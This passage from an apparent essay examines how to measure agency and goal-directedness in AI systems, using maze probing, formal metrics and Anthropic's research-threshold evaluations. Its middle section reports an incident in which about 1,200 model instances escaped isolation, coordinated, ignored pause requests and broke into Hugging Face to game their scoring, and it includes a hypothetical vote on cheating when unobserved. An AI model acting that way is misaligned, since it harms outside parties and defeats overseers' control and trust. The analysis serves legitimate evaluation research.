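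A harmless predictor can also become part of a system that acts. Someone could ask it which step would most probably achieve a certain goal, carry out the answer and ask again. In LawZero's design, separate, auditable code handles any actions, and a guardrail blocks answers whose estimated risk is too high. The system as a whole might then count as an agent even if the predictor alone did not.

According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, LawZero started in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, and in November 2026 researchers at Mila, an AI institute in the city, were still building Scientist AI. In Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio expresses growing confidence in the approach but acknowledges that most leading laboratories are still pursuing autonomous agents. One plan is to use Scientist AI as a guardrail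 for such agents. If its predictions could block an agent's actions automatically, it would have more efficacy than the parking-fine chatbot, because its answers would take effect without a person acting on them. The case for its safety would then depend even more on its having no goals of the dangerous kind.

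## A language model in a grid world, and what measurement can settle

A developer who says a system has no dangerous goals needs a way to find out what goals it has. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to do this in a simple setting, with a language model steering through a maze. They used GPT-OSS-20B. OpenAI has published its weights, so outsiders can examine its internal workings as well as its behaviour.

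The model received the whole maze as text, with one symbol for each square, and moved one square at a time until it reached the goal or ran out of moves. It was allowed one and a half times as many moves as the shortest route required. The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares on each side and had six densities of wall, from an open floor to a maze with no loops. Arghal and colleagues generated ten grids for each combination of size and density, 300 in all, and ran the model ten times on each.

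### What the model did

On open floors, all the model's moves lay on a shortest route, but in the densest mazes only 66.6% did. Accuracy also fell as the grids got larger, from 97.3% on the smallest to 78.7% on the largest. We would expect these results from a system that is trying to reach the goal but finds complicated mazes hard, and much the same results from one that follows a crude rule, such as stepping towards the goal whenever no wall is in the way, because the rule fails more often in a dense maze.

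The researchers then changed the grids without changing their difficulty, by reflecting them, rotating them by 90 degrees, exchanging rows and columns, or swapping the start with the goal. They found no significant difference in any of their measures. This is good evidence against a habit tied to one layout, such as a tendency to go right, but not against the crude rule, which works equally well on the changed grids.

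Some other mazes contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The crude rule doesn't explain this well, because the key is useful only for opening the door later. However, the model didn't have to discover what keys and doors do, because this was in its instructions.

When the researchers removed the door but left the now-useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. It reached the goal in 98.9% of them, and 97.2% of its moves were optimal, but three-quarters of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. In a maze with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and doesn't always suppress the association.

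The 67.3% is only weak evidence against a goal of reaching the square. The route with the key was no longer than the other one, so the model could take it without going out of its way. We also can't tell from this figure how often the model would have taken that route without a key on it. The model reached the square slightly less often with the key there (71.4% of runs) than without it (75.5%), but with about 100 runs of each kind, this gap could easily be due to chance.

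The results from the maze without a door are more telling, because there the model sometimes left its route for the key. It may have a weak second goal of collecting keys, or it may just be easily distracted. An experimenter could measure how strongly the key attracts the model by moving the key farther and farther from the route, but someone would still have to decide how strong an attraction counts as a goal.

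### What the researchers found inside it

Behaviour alone often can't show whether a mistake comes from a lack of purpose or from a false belief. Someone who hurries to the wrong platform is still trying to catch the train. Arghal and colleagues therefore used probes, small programs trained to extract information from the numbers inside a network.

One probe predicted what each square of the maze contained, using the model's activations from just before it began to reason about its move. The predictions were correct about 70% of the time. The probe's best estimates of where the model and the goal were had an average error of less than two squares, even on the largest grids, but it was much worse at locating walls.

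The researchers then worked out which moves would have been best if the probe's map had been correct. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 57.9% were optimal on the map, which suggests that many errors came from the model's inaccurate picture of the maze. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the model's moves fitted the real maze slightly better than the map (about 87% were optimal there), and with only four possible moves, some mistakes will suit an inaccurate map by luck. The fit to the map improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but this also makes more moves count as correct.

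Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model had reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. It got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time before the model had reasoned, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Larger probes did no better overall, so the probe was probably not solving the maze by itself. But random guessing is a weak baseline, because a route to a distant goal often repeats the same move several times.

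A probe can accurately read information from a model even if the model doesn't use that information. To test for use, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the numbers inside the model with those from a maze in which the model or the goal was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they did this in every layer at once, and only at the symbols for the maze or immediately before the move. Replacing the numbers in every layer at the maze symbols is close to showing the model a different maze. Replacing them in a single layer, at the kinds of position where the probes had found the map, had no effect. Arghal and colleagues accept that they have not established a causal link between the map and the moves.

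There is therefore a good case that GPT-OSS-20B has minimal agency in Sebo's sense, at least when the whole maze is visible to it. Intentional agency would require that a belief about where the goal is causes its moves, which is less clear. Better interventions might settle that question, so the doubt is at least partly due to missing evidence.

### Agent or device

Arghal and colleagues don't calculate how likely it is that their model is an agent. Orseau, McGill and Legg had proposed a way to do this from behaviour alone in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They describe a device by listing which output follows each input, and an agent by what it is trying to achieve. In their simulation, a triangle moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. If the triangle is a device, its next move depends only on its last move and what is in front of it, whereas if it is an agent, it is heading for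 one of the balloons, though it may make mistakes.

Each hypothesis gives the observed path a certain probability. If the two hypotheses are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

In one test, the triangle moved at random for 100 steps. The natural logarithm of the path's probability was −141.64 if the triangle was a device and −144.11 if it was an agent, so the path was e^2.47, or about 11.8, times as probable for a device. The probability that the triangle was a device is therefore 11.8/12.8, or 0.92. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the logarithms were −18.16 for a device and −11.31 for an agent, so the path was about 940 times as probable for an agent.

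These probabilities depend on the starting odds. An observer who was initially 90% sure that the triangle was an agent would still be 43% sure after seeing the random walk. They also depend on what we assume agents can do. In another test, the triangle set off for one balloon and then turned towards another. The logarithm was −64.49 for a device and −92.14 for an agent that keeps to one goal, which favours the device, but it was −30.30 for an agent that may occasionally change its goal, which favours the agent.

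The method also compares only two explanations. A rule that gives each of the four directions a probability of 1/4 would give the random walk a log probability of −138.63, which is better than the result under either hypothesis. The figure of 0.92 therefore shows only that "device" fit the walk better than the other hypothesis did, though both fit poorly.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on Dennett's idea that we may credit a system with a goal when doing so helps us predict it. The paper's measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, tracks how much better we can predict a system by assuming it has a certain goal. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right. The cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse can tell which. Suppose the mouse turns towards the cheese 80% of the time.

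To calculate the score, we first choose a candidate goal, in this case getting the cheese. For each possible rate of success, we then find the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so that we assume nothing about the mouse except how good it is at getting cheese. From these behaviours we pick the one that best predicts what the mouse does. The score is the average improvement over guessing:

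score = average of [log *p*(choice) − log(1/*n*)]

Here *p*(choice) is the probability of the mouse's actual choice under the best behaviour, and *n* is the number of options. The best behaviour goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, so the average of log *p* is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. For a coin toss it is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference is 0.19 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), as MacDermott and colleagues report, or 0.28 bits with logarithms to base 2.

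A mouse that turns at random scores 0, and one that always finds the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse would have to turn towards the cheese about 89% of the time to score 0.5 bits, so the score is not a success rate. A mouse that turned away from the cheese 89% of the time would get the same score, since its behaviour is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues note that adding a minus sign would tell the two apart.

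In a small simulated world, MacDermott and colleagues made the goal easier by widening it from one square to four, and the score for optimal behaviour fell from 37.8 to 18.9 nats. Many ways of moving now did well, so doing well was weaker evidence that the system was aiming at the goal.

The choice of variables matters even more. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score if we count its own actions as the goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. The score can also be misleadingly low if we leave out what the system is aiming at. Someone who recorded only whether GPT-OSS-20B reached the goal square would have missed the key's effect on its behaviour.

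### Willingness and capability

A mouse with a blocked nose might find the cheese only half the time however hard it tried, and would then score 0. Kagan and colleagues make a similar point about poker, where the best player can lose through bad luck. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate a system's willingness to pursue a goal from its ability to achieve it. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and capabilities for a given goal, and calculate it as:

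(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of capabilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random would give 15 cm on average, and the model's abilities should allow it to reach 18 cm, but it reaches 17 cm. Its score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67. A less capable model that could reach only 16 cm, and did, would score 1.

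Everitt and colleagues estimated what each model could do by testing the necessary skills separately and simulating how well a model with those skills would do if it combined them. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and each reading of a block's height had a typical error of 10%. A model could take any number of readings. One task was to build the tallest two-block tower. Another was to work out how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. A third was to build those towers while the program randomly changed a fifth of the model's actions and sometimes inserted passages from Wikipedia as a distraction. The last task combined all of these demands.

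Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using three, four and five blocks and running each task 30 times. Most models didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several readings of each block, then took only one of each.

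The scores measured how fully each model used its skills, not how well it performed. No model built the two equal towers perfectly every time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very highly on that task because they did about as well as their skills allowed. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building towers specified for it, but was no better than the other models when it also had to choose them, so its score was lower. The models came in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the scores reflect a fairly stable feature of each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but it still fell well short of what it could do.

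It is less certain that the shortfall comes from unwillingness. A model might be unable to work out how to combine the skills, although, judging by the logs, the models nearly always had the right approach. Long conversations might also impair its performance, but the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps in one conversation, so this can't be the whole explanation. Everitt and colleagues also point out that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing that goal at the expense of the one in the prompt, in which case a low score would show a conflict between goals rather than a lack of them.

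*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence on willingness. The researchers asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. The ratings were fairly stable and correlated modestly with how well the models then did (0.33 to 0.41, where 1 is a perfect match). When a model consistently chose one of two tasks, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average. These correlations could reflect the kind of task, since models both rate and perform coding differently from counting to a billion. The researchers avoided this problem in other experiments by adding the same sentences to the prompt for every task. Calling a task meaningless or futile reduced effort and performance, while encouragement had mixed effects. But one of the discouraging prompts told the model there was no point in trying hard, and a model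 that follows instructions might respond to that by doing less. The five models were also fairly old by 2026, as were the ones Everitt and colleagues tested, so we can't learn much about current systems from either set of results.

### Can anyone measure a goal objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

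Rajcic and Søgaard first remove the cheese from MacDermott and colleagues' example. With no cheese to find, every path is equally good, so a mouse that wanders at random can't be distinguished from one that is pursuing cheese. MacDermott and colleagues have a partial answer, because they prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. If nothing the mouse does changes its chance of getting cheese, all behaviours have the same rate of success. The most random of these is choosing by coin toss, which predicts the mouse's moves no better than chance, so the score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then the highest score any behaviour could get, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal.

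They are right about this, but MacDermott and colleagues can agree, because they describe their score as a measure of the evidence that a set of variables provides, and warn that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't mean there is no goal. For example, an experimenter who wants to know whether a mouse is after cheese should put some in the maze.

Rajcic and Søgaard's argument about the granularity of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese at all, or just to stop being hungry. We can separate many of these goals by experiment, for example by swapping the cheese for another piece or feeding the mouse first. We can also change the symbol for the goal square to see whether GPT-OSS-20B is heading for the goal or only for a familiar letter. But some more detailed goal will always fit all the tests so far, such as reaching the goal square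 only on grids of up to 15 squares a side. The same is true of people. MacDermott and colleagues limit the problem by stating in advance which variables a goal may concern, and mention penalising complicated goals as an alternative.

Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how badly a mouse must want cheese before it counts as wanting it. Swapping the cheese won't answer this, because the question is about what "want" means and would remain even if we knew everything about the mouse.

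Measurement becomes much harder with more than one agent. If two mice compete for the cheese, what one should do depends on what the other will do, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This seriously limits measurement in practice, because many AI systems work with people and with each other. But Rajcic and Søgaard accept that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

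They are also sceptical about looking for goals inside a system, and one study they criticise is *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024). Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies of a language model, correcting some on every token of a text and others on only one or ten random tokens. They then trained a classifier to tell the copies apart by their internal activity. They treated infrequent feedback as a rough stand-in for goal-directedness, on the theory that it favours systems that look far ahead. The classifier also worked on models trained with a different set of mathematics problems, but it may have detected only how often a model received feedback.

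Rajcic and Søgaard object more generally that many different internal arrangements could produce the same goal, so a classifier may have nothing consistent to find. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and found that a classifier could not tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. This is weak support for such a broad conclusion. They acknowledge that the classifier may have caused the failure, and they compared the weights of many separate networks, whereas Arghal and colleagues studied the activity of a single model.

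MacDermott and colleagues could accept most of these criticisms and still call their measure objective in a limited sense. Anyone who uses the same variables, goal and environment will find that the mouse scores 0.28 bits, just as people who use the same frame of reference agree on a passenger's speed. But MacDermott and colleagues couldn't claim that their choice of variables is the only correct one. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), which develops a mathematical theory of treating systems as agents, accepts that there are generally many ways to do so. A realist might go further and treat a high score as fallible evidence of a real property because, according to *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), the usefulness of describing a system as an agent is at least good evidence that it really is one.

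In practice, the two sides are closer than the title of Rajcic and Søgaard's paper suggests. Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to using these measures as tools in suitable settings, as long as researchers make their assumptions clear. They also want more realistic simulations in which researchers observe agents without first deciding what the agents' goals are.

### Probability of agency and degree of agency

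A figure of 0.5 can mean that we are unsure whether a system is an agent, or that it has a middling amount of agency. Suppose we don't know whether a mouse turns towards the cheese 80% of the time or moves at random, and think the two equally likely. The table shows what happens as we watch the mouse turn towards the cheese in exactly 80% of its choices.

| Choices observed | Towards the cheese | Probability that it is the 80% mouse | Estimated score per choice |
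|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.50 | – |
| 5 | 4 | 0.72 | 0.28 bits |
| 20 | 16 | 0.98 | 0.28 bits |
| 100 | 80 | almost 1 | 0.28 bits |

The probabilities come from Bayes' rule, as in Orseau and colleagues' method. After 20 choices, the observed sequence is about 47 times as probable for the 80% mouse as for a random one, which gives a probability of 47/48, or 0.98. The probability rises because there is a fact about how the mouse behaves and each choice provides evidence of it. The score per choice stays the same because it describes the behaviour, not our confidence. If the mouse went towards the cheese 89% of the time, its score would be 0.5 bits. We could confirm that figure as precisely as we liked without finding out whether it is enough to make the mouse an agent.

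The probability in the table also isn't the probability that the mouse is an agent. To get that, we would have to decide whether going towards the cheese 80% of the time is enough to make the mouse an agent. If "agent" is vague and the 80% mouse is a borderline case, there may be no fact about whether it is one. If epistemicists are right, there is a fact even in borderline cases, but no further observations would reveal it.

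A probability that stays at 0.5 whatever we observe is therefore a warning sign. Orseau and colleagues mention Dennett's view that a thermostat is a borderline case, because describing it as reacting to the temperature is about as simple as describing it as trying to control the temperature. If both descriptions predict exactly the same behaviour, every observation is equally probable on each, and a probability that starts at 0.5 will stay there. We may need another kind of evidence, since two systems can behave identically and work differently inside. But we already know how a thermostat works, so "agent" and "device" are probably two descriptions of the same facts, and 0.5 doesn't measure ignorance of anything. Orseau and colleagues accept that one can describe any physical system in either way, and they call their probability subjective.

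We can also be unsure how much agency a system has. Suppose that Ruth knows a system scores 0.5 on some scale of agency, while Omar thinks it equally likely to score 0.1 or 0.9. If each reports only an average, both will report 0.5. Omar should run more tests, whereas Ruth already knows the score and needs a rule for systems in the middle of the scale. Someone acting on an evaluation that reports only the average can't tell which of these is needed.

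A scale divided into levels still needs such a rule. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test that rates how purposeful an AI system is and uses the levels as thresholds for managing risk. A system at level 1 can restate its goal but is unstable or easy to redirect, while one at level 2 can keep to a goal for a short time or within a single context. When the maze contained a useless key, GPT-OSS-20B nearly always reached the goal square, but it picked up the key in 17% of runs. More runs would make that percentage more precise, but an evaluator would still have to decide whether picking up the key that often counts as being easy to redirect.

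## A group of 1,200 AI agents, and which thing is the agent

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several of its models on difficult cybersecurity tasks. Copies of the models that were supposed to run in isolation contacted one another, and many of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. With a mouse or a maze-solver, it is clear which thing to assess for agency, but here the agent might have been the model, each copy of it, or all the copies together.

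METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were in contact and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Each of these agents is an instance, meaning one run of a model on one task, with its own record of its actions and its own budget. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of instances. About 95% of those involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

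Many of the instances had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, and they were looking for another way to pass. METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 instances that joined the attack in the busiest hour. The system classified 97 as wanting information about the scoring program or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other instances or the group. An instance could have several motives, and METR didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. Most of the effort was based on the instances' mistaken belief that the scoring program would check how they had obtained their answers, which OpenAI's version didn't do.

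### Four candidates

The philosopher David Chalmers has similarly asked which thing would have the mind if a language model had one. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), he rejects the model itself, which is an abstract function. The hardware is a poor candidate too, because a single conversation can move between many chips. Chalmers prefers a "thread", a series of runs in which each takes over the conversation from the last. A thread can survive a change of model, as when a chatbot passes a hard question to a slower model. *Where is the Mind?* prefers the single run, even if this means one conversation can involve several minds.

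The July incident involved a looser kind of chain, in which one instance handed its notes to another with the same task and a much larger budget. The successor then directed hundreds of others. The table applies the four conditions from Abel and colleagues' work on the thermostat to this chain and the other candidates.

| Candidate | Boundary | Source of action | Goal | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
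| Trained model | Clear: one set of weights | No: it does nothing until someone runs it | Tendencies, but no task of its own | None during a test, when the weights stay fixed |
| One instance | Clear: one run with its own record | Yes: it chooses its next step | Yes: to pass its task | Yes, until the run ends |
| Chain of instances | Unclear: how much must one run pass to the next? | Yes, through whichever instance is running | Yes, if the successor takes up its predecessor's aims | Yes, over more than one run |
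| Whole group | Unclear: 1,200 were in contact, but 700 joined the attack | Yes, through its members | Perhaps: a general way to pass | Yes, though members got in each other's way |

A single instance is the clearest minimal agent of the four. The model is the weakest candidate, at least on a frame that leaves out its training. Nearly all the instances that came across the attack ran on the same model, yet most joined and a few refused, so the decision to join seems to belong to the instance. The model still matters, because its training explains why so many instances decided the same way.

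The chain and the group are harder to classify. There is little doubt that a chain contains an agent at every moment, but it is unclear whether the same agent continues from one run to the next. For the group, it is unclear whether there is another agent besides its members.

### Did the group act as one?

A common goal doesn't make a group an agent. In an example from the philosopher John Searle, people scattered around a park all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. Each of them wants to stay dry, and we don't need to suppose that the crowd wants anything.

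*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts a group as a collective agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed predicts what it does. The paper's simplest example is the actor and critic that Kenton and colleagues modelled either as two agents or as one. Neither component is trying to get the reward, but a model that treats the pair as one reward-seeking agent predicts their behaviour correctly. Agency can therefore exist at several levels at once. Jørgensen and colleagues also require an agent's behaviour to change in some circumstances, to exclude trivial goals such as the zero reward function, which fits even a rock.

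The group passes part of this test. Once one instance had found a promising way into Hugging Face, the share of instances taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% within a day. Someone could have predicted this from knowing that the group wanted information about the scoring program, or from knowing only that each member wanted it, as with the people in the park. Interest in the attack later fell when it produced nothing useful about scoring. This also fits a group goal, but it is weak evidence because many instances, including the main coordinators, had stopped running by then.

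Cases are more informative when a member's own goal conflicts with the group's. One instance with a very large budget left agreed to end its run early so that the others could learn from the result. This looks like a member serving the group, although the instance had also reasoned that its own chances were already close to nothing. The group's goal still predicts its choice better than its own goal does. The instance that had first suggested such experiments dropped its own at the last minute because it judged the risk to its task too high, and its own goal predicts that choice better than the group's does.

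On Christian List and Philip Pettit's account, a group is an agent only if it has representations of the world and motivations, acts on them, and keeps them reasonably consistent. Being able to predict the group's behavior successfully is not enough. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies the idea to groups of AI systems, such as fully automated corporations, whose representations and motivations may differ from their members'. An imaginary vote among three instances shows how this can happen. All three agree that they should cheat if and only if the task is impossible and nobody would notice.

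| | Is the task impossible? | Would cheating go unnoticed? | Should we cheat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Instance B | Yes | No | No |
| Instance C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the group adopts the majority view on every question, it accepts both reasons for cheating but rejects the conclusion that it should cheat. It can avoid this inconsistency by voting only on the reasons and drawing the conclusion from them. It will then cheat, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. List and Pettit hold that a group needs a way to handle such conflicts to have a stable point of view of its own.

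The 1,200 instances could coordinate, but not reliably. They divided up the work, and one coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. They also developed conventions for pausing or vetoing one another's plans. One instance that wanted to email a stranger to ask for access to data consulted the others and dropped the idea when one of them vetoed it. But another allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan before going ahead. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes instances that ignored requests to pause and blocked each other's work, and concludes that the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

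Some smaller teams came closer. In one team, only a single instance was allowed to change a shared resource. When it stopped responding, a teammate looked up how the team had dealt with an earlier absence, announced a countdown, and took over after nobody objected. The original owner accepted this when it returned. A team rule explains what the teammate did, even though breaking the rule would have been quicker.

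The whole group probably fails List and Pettit's conditions but is a plausible borderline case on the behavioural account. Better records might show how often members put the group's goal before their own. Someone would still have to decide how often is enough, though, so the doubt is partly due to vagueness.

### Can the number of agents be indeterminate?

Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023), in *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, imagine a computer orbiting a planet and 200 robots on the surface, all in constant contact. They assume that computers can be conscious. If the robots only relay what their cameras see and the computer does all the thinking, there is presumably one mind. If the robots and the computer all think for themselves and exchange occasional messages, there are 201 minds. In a third case, the connections are quick and rich, but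 not quite enough to make a single mind. They think there may then be determinately at least one person but no determinate number of persons.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, imagine joining two separate conscious brains one nerve connection at a time until they form a single conscious subject. They then argue by elimination, as Schwitzgebel does for borderline consciousness. They set aside, as too radical, the views that the number of subjects never changes or is always zero. If the number changed suddenly, one tiny connection would make the difference between two subjects and one, and this would have to happen in every possible way of joining any two brains. They conclude that some cases fall between one subject and two. An epistemicist could reply that the sudden change happens at a connection nobody can identify.

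We can build a similar series for agents. Suppose two instances work on the same program and exchange one message a day, then one an hour, then one a minute. Next they share their notes. Finally, before every step, each reads everything the other has written, and either can cancel the other's next action. There are two agents at the start, and at the end we would naturally speak of one agent with two sets of tools, but no single message seems to turn two agents into one.

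The argument is easier to make for agents than for conscious subjects. Schwitzgebel and Nelson define a subject narrowly, as a bundle of experiences that occur together, because people resist the conclusion most under that definition. They expect broader definitions that include memory or values to make it easier to accept. Agency involves memories, plans and goals, all of which two systems can share to varying degrees, and the argument doesn't require imagining how it would feel to be one and a half agents. Suppose one of their robots has its own plan to pick one flower, with a strength of 3.4, and the orbiting computer has a plan to pick another, with a strength of 2.6. If the stronger plan always wins, wherever it came from, it may be unclear whether the robot or the whole system chose the flower.

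People find it strange that one conscious subject could be part of another, but they often treat a company and its employees as agents at the same time. A group can be an agent while its members remain agents too. So if the July group was an agent, there were about 1,201 agents rather than one. And if agency can exist at several levels, the question "how many agents were there?" may be incomplete until someone names a level. At the level of instances, the answer is about 1,200. The instances were far from the merged end of the series, because each had its own record and budget and could refuse to take part.

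The number of agents is more plausibly indeterminate in the chain. The successor had its predecessor's task and notes, but it chose a name that would tell the two apart and thanked the predecessor for its help. For a while, both were running. If the predecessor had passed on its complete record and then stopped, we would probably say that one agent had continued in a new run, but if it had passed on a single line, we would say that a second agent had taken over the job. Many handovers are possible between these two, and nothing seems to determine how much must be passed on for the successor to count as the same agent.

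It may therefore be indeterminate whether the July group is an agent at all. The chain may be a different case, in which there is certainly agency but no fact about how many agents there are. In supervaluationist terms, "at least one agent worked on this task" is true of the chain on every way of making "agent" precise, while "exactly one agent worked on this task" is true on some and false on others. Doubt about whether the group is an agent also makes the total number of agents uncertain by one, but doubt about how to count the runs in a chain gives no reason to doubt that anything acted.

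In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) look for a way to count AI systems, because a penalty can't deter one system if it falls on another. They imagine an assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, and ask whether there are now eighteen agents or one. They would count persistent units with coherent goals, but models, instances and threads don't reliably match such units, since copies may share all, some or none of their goals. They therefore propose creating such units through a new kind of company, run by AI systems, that owns the computing power they need. This would give the systems a reason to share control only with others that have the same goals. It could make agents easier to count in future, but it wouldn't tell us how many there were in a group that had formed without such a company.

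### Which unit a test has tested

An evaluator can leave open how many agents there are but still has to decide what to test. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running instance of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Some of the group's experiments gave results only after the instance that ran them had stopped, so a lone instance could never have used those results. Even a careful test of single instances would miss such abilities.

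Testing instances separately could also miss goals. OpenAI found that instances adopted goals from one another. One paused because it recognised that running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems went beyond its task, but it continued when another instance told it to go ahead. If it had been tested alone, it might have stopped there, and the evaluator would have recorded a refusal. Similarly, someone who questioned the three voting instances separately would find that most opposed cheating.

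Small tests can also miss rare behavior that appears at larger scale. Suppose one instance in 1,000 tries to contact others. A test of 100 separate instances has about a 90% chance of containing none that do (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90), while a run of 20,000 would contain about 20. One may be enough to start a group if most of the others join in when they find it.

Testing only groups wouldn't be enough, because the result might not apply to any particular member. Some instances refused to take part in the attack, and a verdict on the group would hide this. Evaluators probably need to test groups, single instances on their own, and single instances that receive instructions from others.

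A report should therefore state which model the evaluator tested, how many instances ran at once, whether they could communicate, and whether any could leave notes for a successor. It should also describe the instructions and safeguards around them. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure on the same tasks, and found that its normal ChatGPT setup could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. Where counting instances is misleading, a report could give the total amount of computation, which *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) suggests as a way to measure scale without deciding where one individual ends and another begins. The statement "The model did not attack other systems" is too vague to rely on if the evaluator observed only 100 instances, each working alone for an hour.

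## Anthropic's threshold for automated research, and how to classify in doubt

After evaluators test a system, someone has to decide what safeguards the results call for. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI systems that can do AI research. The threshold concerns autonomous research ability, which is only one component of agency. A guide dog is an agent but can't do research, and a program could in principle speed up research a great deal even if a person had to approve every step. Still, Anthropic had to say several times in 2026 whether its models had crossed the threshold, and its answers show how a company classifies systems when it isn't sure.

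### The threshold before and after February 2026

Anthropic first published its scaling policy in September 2023 and added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. Under the version in force from May 2025, a model crossed this threshold, called AI R&D-4, if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, uses this wording. If the model crossed the threshold, the company would have to protect it against theft to a standard called ASL-3, which it was already doing. The company would also have to make a case that it had reduced the risks from a model with harmful goals to an acceptable level. A higher threshold, AI R&D-5, was for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress.

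Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 24 February, instead has a single threshold for AI that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large teams of the best researchers in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. For AI research, Anthropic added a working test of whether a model "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

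The new wording changes the threshold rather than clarifying it, because some clear cases meet one version and not the other. A model that could replace every junior researcher but added little to senior researchers' work would cross the old threshold but probably not the new one. A model that doubled the pace of progress but couldn't do a week's work without help would cross only the new one.

The consequences of crossing a threshold also changed. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old policy as a binary trigger, under which the company would stop training a model that passed a threshold unless it could be certain the model was safe. Anthropic now says what it plans to do at each threshold, and recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that its systems are safe. It says it made the change because fixed lists of controls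 had turned out to be too rigid, and because one company's pause might make the world less safe if less careful competitors carried on.

### Claude Opus 4.6 in the "gray zone"

Anthropic designed a set of tests to rule out AI R&D-4. A model that failed them almost certainly couldn't do an entry-level researcher's job, but passing only meant that Anthropic had to look more closely. Opus 4.6 passed most of them. It made a program for training a small language model run 34 times faster, when the pass mark was four times. On a set of scaled-down research projects it scored 0.6124, just above the cut-off of 0.6. It failed to write a good enough compiler (a program that translates code), handling 66% of the complex test cases when it needed 90%. It also fell slightly short on a test for a lower level of ability, solving an average of 21.24 out of 45 hard software problems when the pass mark was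 half, so the results didn't fit a single scale of research ability.

Anthropic concluded that most of the tests were saturated, meaning that Opus 4.6 did too well on them for the results to rule anything out. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The survey asked whether, with three months of improvements to the software around it, the model would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the higher answers. It reported that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection, and it gave the final result as none out of 16. The staff estimated that the model raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. They also reported that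 it lacked taste, had trouble revising its plans, and couldn't manage a week of ambiguous work by itself.

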